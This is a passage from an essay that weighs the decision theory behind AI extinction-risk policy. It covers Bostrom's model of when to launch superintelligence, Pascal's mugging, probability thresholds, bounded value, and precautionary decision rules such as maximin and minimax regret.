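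The reply is fair for the simplest model, and the paper says that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But its abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which sounds like a judgment about what is acceptable. The comparison also applies to the later models. In the basic timing model, a launch at 19% risk has the same value as a procedure that is certain to kill 19% of people.

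The argument for regulation also treats a risk to everyone as equivalent to certain death for some, so its supporters can't reject this way of counting only when it favors speed. Someone who finds the 97% procedure monstrous has a reason to doubt expected value as the only test of a policy, whether it favors speed or caution.

### What people want besides long lives

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out most of what people care about, because it counts how long and how well people alive today would live but mostly ignores their other preferences. Häggström thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years, they would call the question crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Overriding their answer for their own good would be paternalistic, and Häggström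 adds that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown the conclusion. If readers object to it, Bostrom can answer that the paper only works out what follows from counting existing people, although other readers may take it as advice. This is a reasonable worry about how people will use the paper, but it doesn't affect the calculation. Häggström's complaint that the paper ignores future generations is even less relevant here, because the argument for regulation based on people alive today ignores them too.

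The point about preferences is stronger, because the wishes of living people are part of what counts for them. Many parents would refuse a gamble that might kill their children, even if it raised the whole family's life expectancy. Bostrom replies that grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He expects these preferences to roughly cancel out.

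People alive today might gain more from hurrying AI if they cared only about how long their relatives live. But they may also want humanity to continue after they die, which favors slowing AI, and no similar wish favors hurrying it. Bostrom agrees that people have this preference, but leaves it for a separate analysis that would include future generations. It also belongs in an analysis that counts only people alive today, to the extent that they would give something up for it.

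People who would give up even a little of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely could accept a much longer delay. In Bostrom's basic model, with an initial risk of 5% and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people who care only about their own life expectancy should launch AI immediately. People who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for a better chance of human survival could wait about five years, which would reduce the risk at launch to 2.9%. How much people would give up is uncertain. In the survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, most people did not at first judge extinction to be uniquely bad, and governments spend far more on their current citizens than on the distant future.

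The best launch date also differs among people alive today. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may have no chance of benefiting from a launch in ten years, while a healthy 20-year-old can easily wait. People in poverty may have less to lose and more to gain than people who live comfortably. Bostrom concludes that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should generally favor an earlier launch. But the old and the poor would benefit only if they received the life-extending treatments, and Bostrom's models assume that everyone who survives the launch does. If only rich people could afford the treatments, the argument from poverty would fail, and the average gain would be much smaller.

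### Could medicine improve without superintelligence?

The surgery comparison is most persuasive if no other treatment is available. A heart patient who expected a safe drug within five years would be much less willing to have a dangerous operation. Similarly, if medical progress kept people alive longer, they would lose less by waiting for safer AI.

Bostrom accepts this. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it. Most people now alive would still be there to benefit, since their risk of dying during the wait would be lower than over ten years at present death rates. They could decide to wait before the improvement arrived.

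Bostrom does not estimate how likely this is. He tries many rates of safety progress and levels of risk, but his main results assume that death rates stay the same until the launch. Even a moderate chance of better medicine in the next 20 or 30 years would lengthen the best delay, especially for younger people. Bostrom does test a case in which mortality falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. The best delay becomes longer, but usually not by much, because most of the safety gains come early and he discounts the future by 3% a year. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the best delay becomes much longer when the risk is still high.

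Jones asks whether developers could concentrate on narrow AI, such as systems built for medical research. If such systems could do most of the research needed to find new treatments, people alive today would lose far less from a rule that stopped only the most general and powerful systems than from one that stopped all AI. Bostrom replies that medical help from weaker AI is a reason to delay any pause as long as possible, because AI close to superintelligence would help medicine more than today's systems do. That is right if the systems developed along the way are safe, but an earlier pause would be better if they become dangerous before they become very useful for medicine.

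### Is the promise of long life speculative too?

Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for evidence applies to the benefits of AI as much as to its risks, since we can't determine from past cases or an established theory whether superintelligence would cure aging. The figure of 1,400 years comes from extending the death rate of healthy young adults indefinitely, which assumes a treatment that keeps everyone's body young. It is not evidence that such a treatment is possible, or that superintelligence would find one soon.

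Bostrom calls the assumption conservative because it leaves out progress against accidents and infections, as well as stranger possibilities such as copying a mind onto a computer. But it is conservative only for someone who expects superintelligence to end aging. In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch could instead leave people alive under permanent oppression, a given probability of failure would be a stronger reason to wait.

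But the benefits and risks are connected. Jones points out that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity's existence. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be that powerful should lower their estimates of both, which may leave the balance much the same. The connection is loose, though, because doing great harm may be easier than curing disease or aging. An AI system might help someone create a deadly virus long before any system could stop the human body from aging.

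The expected loss from delaying AI depends on the chance that AI would cure aging if it didn't kill everyone. Someone who puts that chance at 10%, and expects few other medical benefits, should multiply the loss from a year's delay by a tenth. The delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.92%.

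## When is a probability too small to act on?

The calculations for and against delaying AI all multiply a probability by the number of lives at stake. This method can lead to absurd choices when the probability is tiny and the payoff is enormous, and some critics think the case for regulating AI is an example. A 1% risk of extinction is not tiny, though one person's vote or donation may change that risk by only a tiny amount.

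### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the 17th century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they doubt his existence, because believers lose little if wrong and gain eternal happiness if right. *Pascal's Wager Revisited* (Jordan, 1998) sets out a familiar version that uses expected value. If the reward is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected value of belief infinite, so belief beats every alternative with a finite payoff.

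The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that many gods are possible. Ozy Brennan, in the essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, imagines a god who hides from the world and eternally punishes anyone who believes in God anyway. If such a god is possible, belief also brings a chance of infinite loss, and the calculation no longer favors it.

Pascal's mugging needs only finite payoffs. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) retells the version Bostrom published in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for a wallet containing 10 livres and promises to bring back double the amount the next day. Pascal refuses. When the mugger offers ten times the amount, Pascal replies that the chance of seeing the money is 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the amount, so the expected return is twice what Pascal would give up. Eventually the mugger claims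 to have magic powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss. If Pascal thinks there is a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will deliver, the expected gain is 100 days of bliss, which is easily worth a wallet.

Pascal could answer that bigger promises are less believable. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, he puts the chance of receiving x days of bliss at 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so the expected gain from any promise is less than a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same promise, which makes the expected gain unlimited again. Pascal can choose a probability that falls even faster, but his only reason is that he wants to keep the wallet. Hiller and Hasan's proposed solution resembles the many-gods objection. Other strangers might reward Pascal for refusing, so the tiny chances on each side can cancel out.

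### Is the probability or the payoff to blame?

Tiny probabilities cause trouble for expected-value reasoning when they are combined with huge payoffs, especially payoffs that can keep growing as the probability shrinks. A tiny chance of an ordinary payoff has almost no expected value, and hardly anyone objects to preventing a probable disaster that would kill billions. Lewis (2023) points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a payoff of 10⁴⁰ has the same expected value as a certain payoff of 10²⁰, but few people would treat the two as equal.

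Counting only people alive today limits the number of lives at stake to eight billion. Brennan describes people who argue that a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the long-term future matters more than anything else, because septillions of beings may live in it. That chance is worth 1,000 lives for every septillion beings, but only eight trillionths of a life for eight billion people, or less than a hundredth of a cent at $10 million per life.

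When the payoff is capped, expected value sets a minimum probability worth acting on. If a measure costs C and could save at most M, it is worth adopting only if its chance of success is at least C/M. Eight billion lives at $10 million each are worth $80 quadrillion, so a rule that costs $100 billion would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 800,000 to be worthwhile for the world as a whole.

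Longtermists are open to the objection that they act on probabilities that are too small. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) compares trying to improve the far future with trying to do good sooner. On some plausible assumptions about the world, trying to improve the far future has the higher expected value, largely because of tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

But limiting the number of people isn't quite enough. The present-people argument also needs a limit on what each life can be worth. In Pascal's mugging, the mugger offers quadrillions of days of life to a single person, and Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, notes that even person-affecting views can allow outcomes of unlimited value. The value of a statistical life (VSL) provides a limit because it depends on what people would pay. Bostrom's 1,400-year lives raise the stakes about 35-fold,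 but they are still finite. A promise that AI will give everyone endless life would bring the problem back, and it would support hurrying AI as easily as making AI safe.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

One way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the 18th century as a solution to the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if this takes n tosses. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible n adds $1 to the expected value. Because n has no limit, the expected value is infinite, although half of all games pay only $2.

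Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) takes the same view and warns that people who always maximize expected utility can needlessly face a high probability of ending up "poor and on death's door". Nicholas Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) argues that rationality does not require people to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) explains that Smith permits people to ignore tiny probabilities, while Monton thinks they should ignore them.

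Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds for ignoring a probability. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people usually ignored that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily death risks of a 47-year-old and a 37-year-old man. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but allows people to differ within reason. A 1-in-100 risk of extinction counts in full under any of these thresholds. A 1-in-10,000 risk equals Buffon's threshold and exceeds the others. A one-in-a-billion risk is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but far above Monton's.

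No threshold excludes all the objectionable gambles and nothing else. If payoffs are unlimited, someone who uses Monton's threshold must still prefer a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of a large enough prize to any certain benefit. Buffon's threshold rules that out, but it also rules out precautions that most people consider sensible.

The result also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging*, a 1-in-100 risk per century is roughly a 1-in-5-billion risk per minute. Someone with Buffon's threshold could ignore the risk in each minute and so ignore the whole 1%. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says it would be "mad" to dismiss a high total risk this way, but finds it hard to see how a simple threshold could avoid doing so. Shulman and Thornley's package has the same problem, because it reduces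 each American's risk of death by more than Buffon's threshold over a decade but by less than the threshold in any one year.

Small risks can also add up across people. In an example from Kosonen, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The shot briefly excites everyone, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible. If everyone ignores their own risk, the shot looks good for each of them, even though the bullet will probably hit someone.

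Extinction differs from the gunshot because it would kill everyone together. If each of eight billion people independently faced a one-in-a-billion risk of death, about eight would die, and the chance that nobody would die is only 0.03%. If AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is also eight, but almost certainly nobody will die. A small extinction risk therefore doesn't grow with the number of people who face it, though it can become large when added up over years, AI systems or developers.

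### Can a better threshold avoid these problems?

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a more careful version called tail discounting. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at the extreme ends, except to break ties. An outcome is in the bottom end if the chance of that outcome or anything worse is below the threshold. Dividing a risk into minutes then makes no difference, because the chances of all equally bad outcomes are added together.

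Kosonen thinks tail discounting would usually leave extinction in the calculation, as long as even worse outcomes are likely enough. This defense is weaker if only people alive today count, since hardly anything is worse for them than everyone dying. Extinction then ranks as the worst outcome, and it counts only if its total probability from all causes exceeds the threshold. A 1% risk from AI easily exceeds Buffon's threshold. Even a one-in-a-billion risk from AI would count if other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, had already brought the total above the threshold.

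Tail discounting has its own problems. Kosonen shows that someone who follows it may accept a series of trades and end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that every precise way of ignoring small probabilities either still favors some extreme long shots or leads to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

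Simpler thresholds have a more practical fault. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that people who ignore a possibility because it is unlikely no longer care how unlikely it is or how bad it would be. An AI developer who ignored every probability below Buffon's threshold would have no reason to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of extinction to one in a billion, even if doing so cost almost nothing.

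### Following expected value to the end

Wilkinson accepts "fanaticism", the conclusion that the thresholds are meant to avoid. This is the view that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some larger benefit would make the gamble better. In one of Wilkinson's examples, you can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson grants that choosing the research seems absurd, but argues that every way of avoiding this choice has worse implications.

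Intuition is unreliable here because people often treat even a 1% chance as zero. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a 1% extinction risk because it feels small, though they don't prove that a one-in-a-quadrillion chance matters.

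Wilkinson also answers Smith and Monton. Smith argues that people can't calculate exact probabilities, so any decision rule must tolerate small errors. Smith concludes that if you may ignore outcomes with zero probability, you may also ignore outcomes whose probability is below some small number ε. Wilkinson replies that this rule would need a margin of error too, so you could ignore outcomes with probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. As Wilkinson reads Smith, the threshold may also vary between decisions, and in a choice with finitely many outcomes it lies below the probability of the least likely one. On that reading, Smith's theory would not let a government with a finite list of outcomes ignore any AI risk on the list.

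Monton argues that people live only once, while gambles with tiny chances of success match their average result only over more tries than anyone lives to make. Wilkinson thinks this may be a good reason for caution with one's own life, but not when the welfare of the whole world is at stake, because countless people make decisions that affect it and their gains and losses can average out. This reply works less well for extinction, because a disaster that kills everyone would affect all decision-makers at once and leave nobody whose later luck could make up for it. But the fact that such a loss can't be averaged out is hardly a reason to ignore the risk.

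### The devil's 50,000 offers

Beckstead and Thomas show why it is hard to reject fanaticism. In their example, you are about to die and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 99.9%. You accept, and he offers another for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², or about 99.8%. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. But after 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

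Any theory of how to compare such gambles must therefore have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain benefit and any tiny probability, some large enough payoff makes the gamble better.
- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

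Monton's view is timid, and Wilkinson's is reckless. Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with both kinds of view, but they are also reluctant to give up transitivity.

On a timid theory, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives could be at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose we change the first gamble in small steps, each of which multiplies the number of lives saved by ten in 99% of the winning cases and saves one fewer life in the other 1%. Each step seems to improve the gamble. After 1,000 steps, it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each step is an improvement, the final gamble must be better than the first, which contradicts the timid theory.

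The paradox requires payoffs that can grow without limit. If nobody could live for more than another 1,400 years, you should stop after the fourth trade, with a ticket that works 99.6% of the time, because a fifth ticket would have a lower probability and offer no extra years. The same reasoning applies when nobody can save more than eight billion lives. Beckstead and Thomas show that under expected value, timidity means that value has an upper limit. Someone who uses expected value, counts only people alive today and limits the value of each life is therefore timid. This is easy to accept when the limit is the number of people who can be saved, since the rejected trade would save nobody extra, but harder when the limit is on the value of each life, since someone might then refuse a vastly longer life because its probability is slightly lower.

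### Limiting the value instead of the probability

Another option is to count every probability, however small, but limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Economists and decision theorists often assume such a limit, and Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require one. With a limit, the mugger's promises eventually stop becoming more valuable, so they can no longer make up for their improbability.

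The effect on AI policy depends on how high the limit is. Suppose the badness of n deaths is L × (1 − e^(−n/L)), where L is the limit. If L is one trillion deaths, eight billion deaths count as 7.97 billion, so the result is almost the same as simple expected value. If L is one billion deaths, extinction counts as only about one billion. A catastrophe that killed four billion people would already count as 0.98 billion, and few people would accept that the deaths of the other four billion would make it less than 2% worse.

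Kosonen raises a similar objection about good outcomes. Close to the upper limit, saving some enormous number of people for certain counts as better than almost certainly saving any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas add that the importance of helping people can then depend on unrelated events far away. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could have almost no value. They especially doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can get, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

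The table compares the views for three levels of extinction risk. The numbers are expected deaths, counting only people alive today.

| View | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 80 million | 800,000 | 8 |
| Limit of one billion deaths | 10 million | 100,000 | 1 |
| Buffon's threshold | Counts in full | On the line | Ignored |
| Condorcet's threshold | Counts in full | Counts in full | Ignored |
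| Monton's threshold | Counts in full | Counts in full | Counts in full |

Every view implies that a government should take a 1% risk seriously. The views differ on a one-in-a-billion risk, but this matters little in practice, because removing that risk would be worth only about $3.4 million to Americans if each life is valued at $10 million. The same calculation gives $340 billion for a 1-in-10,000 risk, so anyone who ignores risks of that size has to explain why such a large sum should count for nothing.

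### Everyday precautions against one-in-a-million risks

Lewis argues that people should treat a probability of at least one in a million like any other probability, because societies already act on risks that small. Jet engines fail roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of an engine failure. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every takeoff. Astronomers search for asteroids even though the chance of a "planet killer" hitting Earth in a century is only about one in a million to one in ten million. Most people consider this work sensible.

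Lewis recognizes that the size of a risk depends on how it is divided up. Crossing a road in Britain without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Doing so once a day for 80 years carries a risk of roughly 20%. Lewis therefore suggests treating a risk in the ordinary way if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it.

These examples show that a one-in-a-million risk can matter, but they don't show how much people should give up to reduce it. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes this objection to a similar argument by Greaves and MacAskill about seatbelts and helmets. Wearing a seatbelt is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that people should make any sacrifice, however large, for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit. Seatbelts cost very little, while a rule that stops advanced AI systems could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.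 Lewis can accept this, because he thinks costly precautions should be rejected when their costs exceed their expected benefits, not because someone has called them Pascalian.

Brennan makes a simpler argument, that the probability of human extinction from AI isn't tiny. When Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years, they answered 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%, but nobody said one in a sextillion. Engineers who work on batteries or malaria vaccines don't say that their technology might kill everyone. Brennan thinks the AI safety workers' estimates are too high, partly because people in the field influence one another, and would guess about 1%. But 1% is still an ordinary probability, similar to the share of Americans in prison or of people with red hair.

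Brennan concludes from this that uncertainty about whether a technology will cause extinction justifies "heavy-handed regulatory oversight". That conclusion is premature, because even if the baseline risk is 1%, oversight might not reduce it.

### The chance of making a difference

Thornley argued in April 2026 that a high probability of doom does not answer the charge of Pascal's mugging. Suppose everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads if you hand over your wallet. The stranger can truthfully say that the chance of hell is 50%, but this is no reason to pay, because the chance that paying would change the result is tiny.

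The same point applies to AI. Suppose a licensing law would reduce the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9%. If the law never causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, there are three possibilities:

- In 4.9% of cases, AI kills everyone with or without the law.
- In 95% of cases, humanity survives with or without the law.
- In 0.1% of cases, the law saves everyone.

Both the law's supporters and the critics who call it Pascalian should therefore look at the 0.1%. In the interview, Kosonen discusses the argument for ignoring this last possibility when it is tiny, which she calls the "No Difference Argument". She considers it the strongest of three arguments that use small probabilities against longtermism.

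The chance of preventing extinction depends on who is acting. On Jones's baseline curve, spending $400 billion on AI safety research would cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. If every dollar has the same effect, a donor who gives $1,000 has about a 1-in-8-trillion chance of preventing extinction. A voter has a better chance. Lewis cites work that puts the chance of casting the deciding vote at k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. If there are 100 million voters and only one of two parties would pass the licensing law, the chance that one vote both decides the election and prevents extinction is between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10 billion.

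| Who acts | Chance of preventing extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Donor who gives $1,000 | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |
| Voter in an election with 100 million voters | 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10 billion | 0.08 to 0.8 |
| Government that passes the law | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |

With Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, the donor and the voter should ignore their effects, but the government should act on its effect. With Monton's threshold, all three effects count. The donor may still have a better reason to give the money to something else, because AI safety research at this rate costs $1 million per life saved, compared with $2,000 for the bed nets in Wilkinson's example. The voter might save up to 0.8 lives in expectation by spending an hour at a polling station, which makes voting very worthwhile if the two parties differ this much.

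Disaster can also follow when every member of a group ignores a small chance of preventing it. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defense systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores that chance to avoid a small cost, the asteroid will almost certainly strike, even though together they would almost certainly have stopped it. To avoid this, the operators have to consider what they can do as a group. But then what one operator should do depends on how many others there are, which Kosonen counts as another problem for theories that ignore small probabilities.

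A commenter who works in AI safety made a similar point under Brennan's essay, saying that the risk may be substantial but a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small. Thornley is more optimistic and thinks that only a few personal connections separate most people from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This dispute matters to someone choosing a career, but it matters much less to the argument for regulation, which is about what governments should do. A government can pass a law that binds every developer in its territory.

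### When an action might raise the risk

The stranger in Thornley's example either helps or does nothing, but AI policy can also do harm. A law might move development to a less careful country or give a reckless developer time to catch up. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that a policy prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one.

Suppose a law has a 10% chance of reducing the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points and a 5% chance of backfiring and raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.1 points, or eight million lives saved. If the chance of backfiring is also 10%, the expected benefit is zero. If it is 11%, the expected result is 1.6 million more deaths.

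Hiller and Hasan's reply to the mugger is that Pascal has no more reason to expect a reward for paying than for refusing, so the possibilities may cancel out. A government needs evidence that the possible effects of AI regulation don't cancel out in the same way. Such evidence seems easy to find for some measures. A rule that makes developers protect a dangerous system from thieves would reduce one source of danger, and it is hard to see how it would create an equally large one. But it is uncertain whether a long pause by a single country would reduce the danger or increase it.

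### Small probabilities or groundless ones?

Some critics call AI risk Pascalian because they think the probability is tiny, and others because they think nobody has good grounds for assigning any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the second objection. They would demand the same evidence for an estimate of 10% as for one of 0.01%, so pointing out that 1% is an ordinary probability doesn't answer them.

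One of these complaints can apply without the other. A one-in-ten-million risk of a giant asteroid impact is small, but astronomers have good evidence for it and can sensibly use it to decide how much to spend on telescopes. The mugger's story has no evidence behind it, so Pascal could be wrong about its probability by a factor of a billion and never find out. Estimates of extinction from AI are much larger than the asteroid figure but much less well supported.

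Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that poor evidence is a better reason to ignore tiny probabilities than a fixed threshold. Our evidence is usually too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, and sometimes this justifies rounding them down to zero. This is a convincing way to dismiss the mugger. It doesn't justify rounding AI risk down to zero, because even the skeptical forecasters put the danger at about 0.1%. Rounding that down would require a reason to think their estimate is several orders of magnitude too high, not just uncertain.

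Weak evidence justifies lowering the estimated benefits of a policy. Brennan mentions the "optimizer's curse", in which people who choose the option that looks best often choose one whose benefits they have overestimated. The error tends to be larger when the estimates are more speculative. A government that compares 50 AI rules and picks the one with the highest estimated benefit should therefore expect a smaller benefit than estimated. If officials think the chosen rule cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a cautious analyst might use 0.01 instead. The rule would still save 800,000 lives worldwide in expectation. For Americans alone, the benefit would be about $340 billion at $10 million per life, so the rule would be worthwhile for them at a cost of $50 billion but not $1 trillion.

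## Can the case rest on caution instead of expected value?

An expected-value calculation requires a probability of extinction, and forecasters' estimates for this century run from about 0.1% to 20%. Some supporters of regulation argue that governments don't have to choose one estimate, because a danger this serious justifies caution even when nobody knows how likely it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, or to decision rules that ignore probabilities.

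The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a version limited to cost-effective measures. Under the strong form, nobody should carry on an activity that might cause serious harm until they have shown it is safe. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development came close to the strong form, because its signatories wanted powerful systems built only once people were confident that the risks would be manageable.

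The weak form rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing but leaves open what governments should do. Anyone who uses expected value can accept it, since they already act on best guesses. The strong form could justify a ban, because no developer can prove that a new and more powerful kind of system is safe before building it.

### Three ways to choose

Maximin and minimax regret are decision rules that don't use probabilities. Maximin ranks options only by their worst possible outcomes. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the choice that would have been best in hindsight, and minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

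Suppose a government can either ban advanced AI or leave it alone, and the average person has 40 years left to live. If AI is dangerous, leaving it alone kills everyone at once. If AI is safe, it adds 20 years to each life. The ban works perfectly but gives up those 20 years.

| Years of life left | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 40 | 40 |
| No rule | 0 | 60 |

With a 5% chance that AI is dangerous, having no rule gives an expected 57 years (95% of 60), compared with 40 under the ban. As in Bostrom's comparison, the ban is better only if the danger is more likely than one in three. Maximin favors the ban at any probability, because the worst outcome is 40 years with the ban and 0 without it. Minimax regret also favors the ban here, because choosing it wrongly loses people 20 years, while wrongly choosing to have no rule loses them 40.

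The three methods give different answers for other benefits and other rules:

| Proposed rule | Expected value at 5% risk | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, when safe AI would add 20 years | No rule | Ban | Ban |
| Ban, when safe AI would add 1,360 years | No rule | Ban | No rule |
| License that removes the danger and costs each person half a year | License | License | License |
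| License that cuts the risk from 5% to 4.9% and costs each person half a year | No rule | Tie | License |

The first three rows assume a rule that removes the danger completely, which few real rules could do. In the last row, everyone might still die under the license, so its worst outcome is the same as with no rule, and maximin gives no reason to prefer it. Minimax regret favors the license because, in the unlikely case where it makes the difference, everyone would die without it. But minimax regret would favor it just as much if it cut the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. The size of the risk reduction makes no difference under either method, even though that reduction is the license's whole benefit.

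### The legal arguments for caution

Tokson uses maximin to argue for AI regulation. He writes that many scholars of regulation accept precaution when a new technology creates a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm" and nobody can quantify that risk. He argues that AI fits this description, so governments should regulate now instead of waiting for better numbers. Tokson supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI systems. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

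Tokson's argument is better than its maximin label suggests. Basic safety requirements can make a catastrophe less likely but can't rule it out, so strict maximin gives no reason to adopt or reject them. But Tokson says regulation is justified if it *reduces* a meaningful catastrophic risk, which is a claim about probability. He also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harms. His position is therefore close to a cautious form of cost-benefit analysis.

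The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks maximin is usually a bad rule for regulators, because avoiding the worst case can cost far more than it is worth. But he allows that it can make sense under deep uncertainty if the worst case is catastrophic. Even then, he sees a problem if removing the danger would be extremely expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, said it suits people who care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum.

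AI may meet the conditions about uncertainty and catastrophe, but the one about gains is in dispute. It holds for people with the "full cup" view, who see little value in living beyond a normal lifespan, but not for someone with a fatal illness that AI might help to cure. The case for caution also depends on the rule being considered. Caution is a reasonable basis for requiring that AI systems be guarded against theft, because this gives up very little, whereas a permanent ban might give up a great deal.

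Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction, but say experts generally agree it isn't zero. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that now covers threats to humanity's existence, and the right to life also requires states to protect people from such threats. They argue that existing AI laws don't meet this duty, because neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention on AI directly addresses extinction.

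An argument from the right to life suits a case that counts only people alive today, since it doesn't depend on anyone's future existence. Its weakness is that the duty it places on states is vague. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and a state could claim to have met a duty to "mitigate" the risk by funding research or requiring companies to publish test results. A nonzero risk is also too low a threshold for triggering the duty, because almost any powerful technology would meet it.

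### When both choices could end in disaster

The most common objection to precaution is that it ignores lost benefits. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching project, reports Sunstein's explanation of why the precautionary principle appeals to people. They hate losses more than they enjoy gains, so they focus on the harm a new technology might do more than on the benefits they would miss without it. They may also assume that natural things are safer, although tobacco is natural and kills people.

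This explanation doesn't refute the principle, because a preference with a psychological cause can still be sensible. Someone who fears losing 40 years of life more than they hope to gain 20 is not making a mistake. But if AI would cure diseases, a ban would also cause deaths by delaying those cures, so a principle that forbids serious harm seems to forbid the ban too.

A second objection is that regulation has catastrophic worst cases of its own. A country that stops its own developers might leave AI development to a less careful rival, whose AI then kills everyone. An agency with the power to shut down any AI project in the world might become a tyranny. Without advanced AI, people might have no defense against an engineered pandemic. The strong precautionary principle therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating, but a government has to do one or the other.

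Maximin ranks policies by their worst outcomes, so it doesn't forbid all of them. For people alive today, tyranny is probably less bad than extinction, and so are deaths from diseases that AI might have cured. But even under strong regulation, a rival's AI could kill everyone, and so could a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. If extinction is possible under every policy, maximin ranks them all equally. Minimax regret has the same problem, because any policy might lead to an extinction that another would have prevented. The natural way to break the tie is to ask which policy makes extinction least likely, and that requires probabilities.

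The third objection is that a rule that ignores probabilities lets any imaginable disaster determine policy. Someone could claim that the next AI system will open a portal to hell, or that failing to build it will anger a god who then destroys the Earth. Neither claim should influence policy, but under this rule we can't dismiss them for being improbable. This is a worse form of Pascal's mugging, because any chance of a worse outcome is enough, and the mugger no longer has to promise a payoff large enough to make up for its tiny probability.

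### Does a threshold bring probabilities back?

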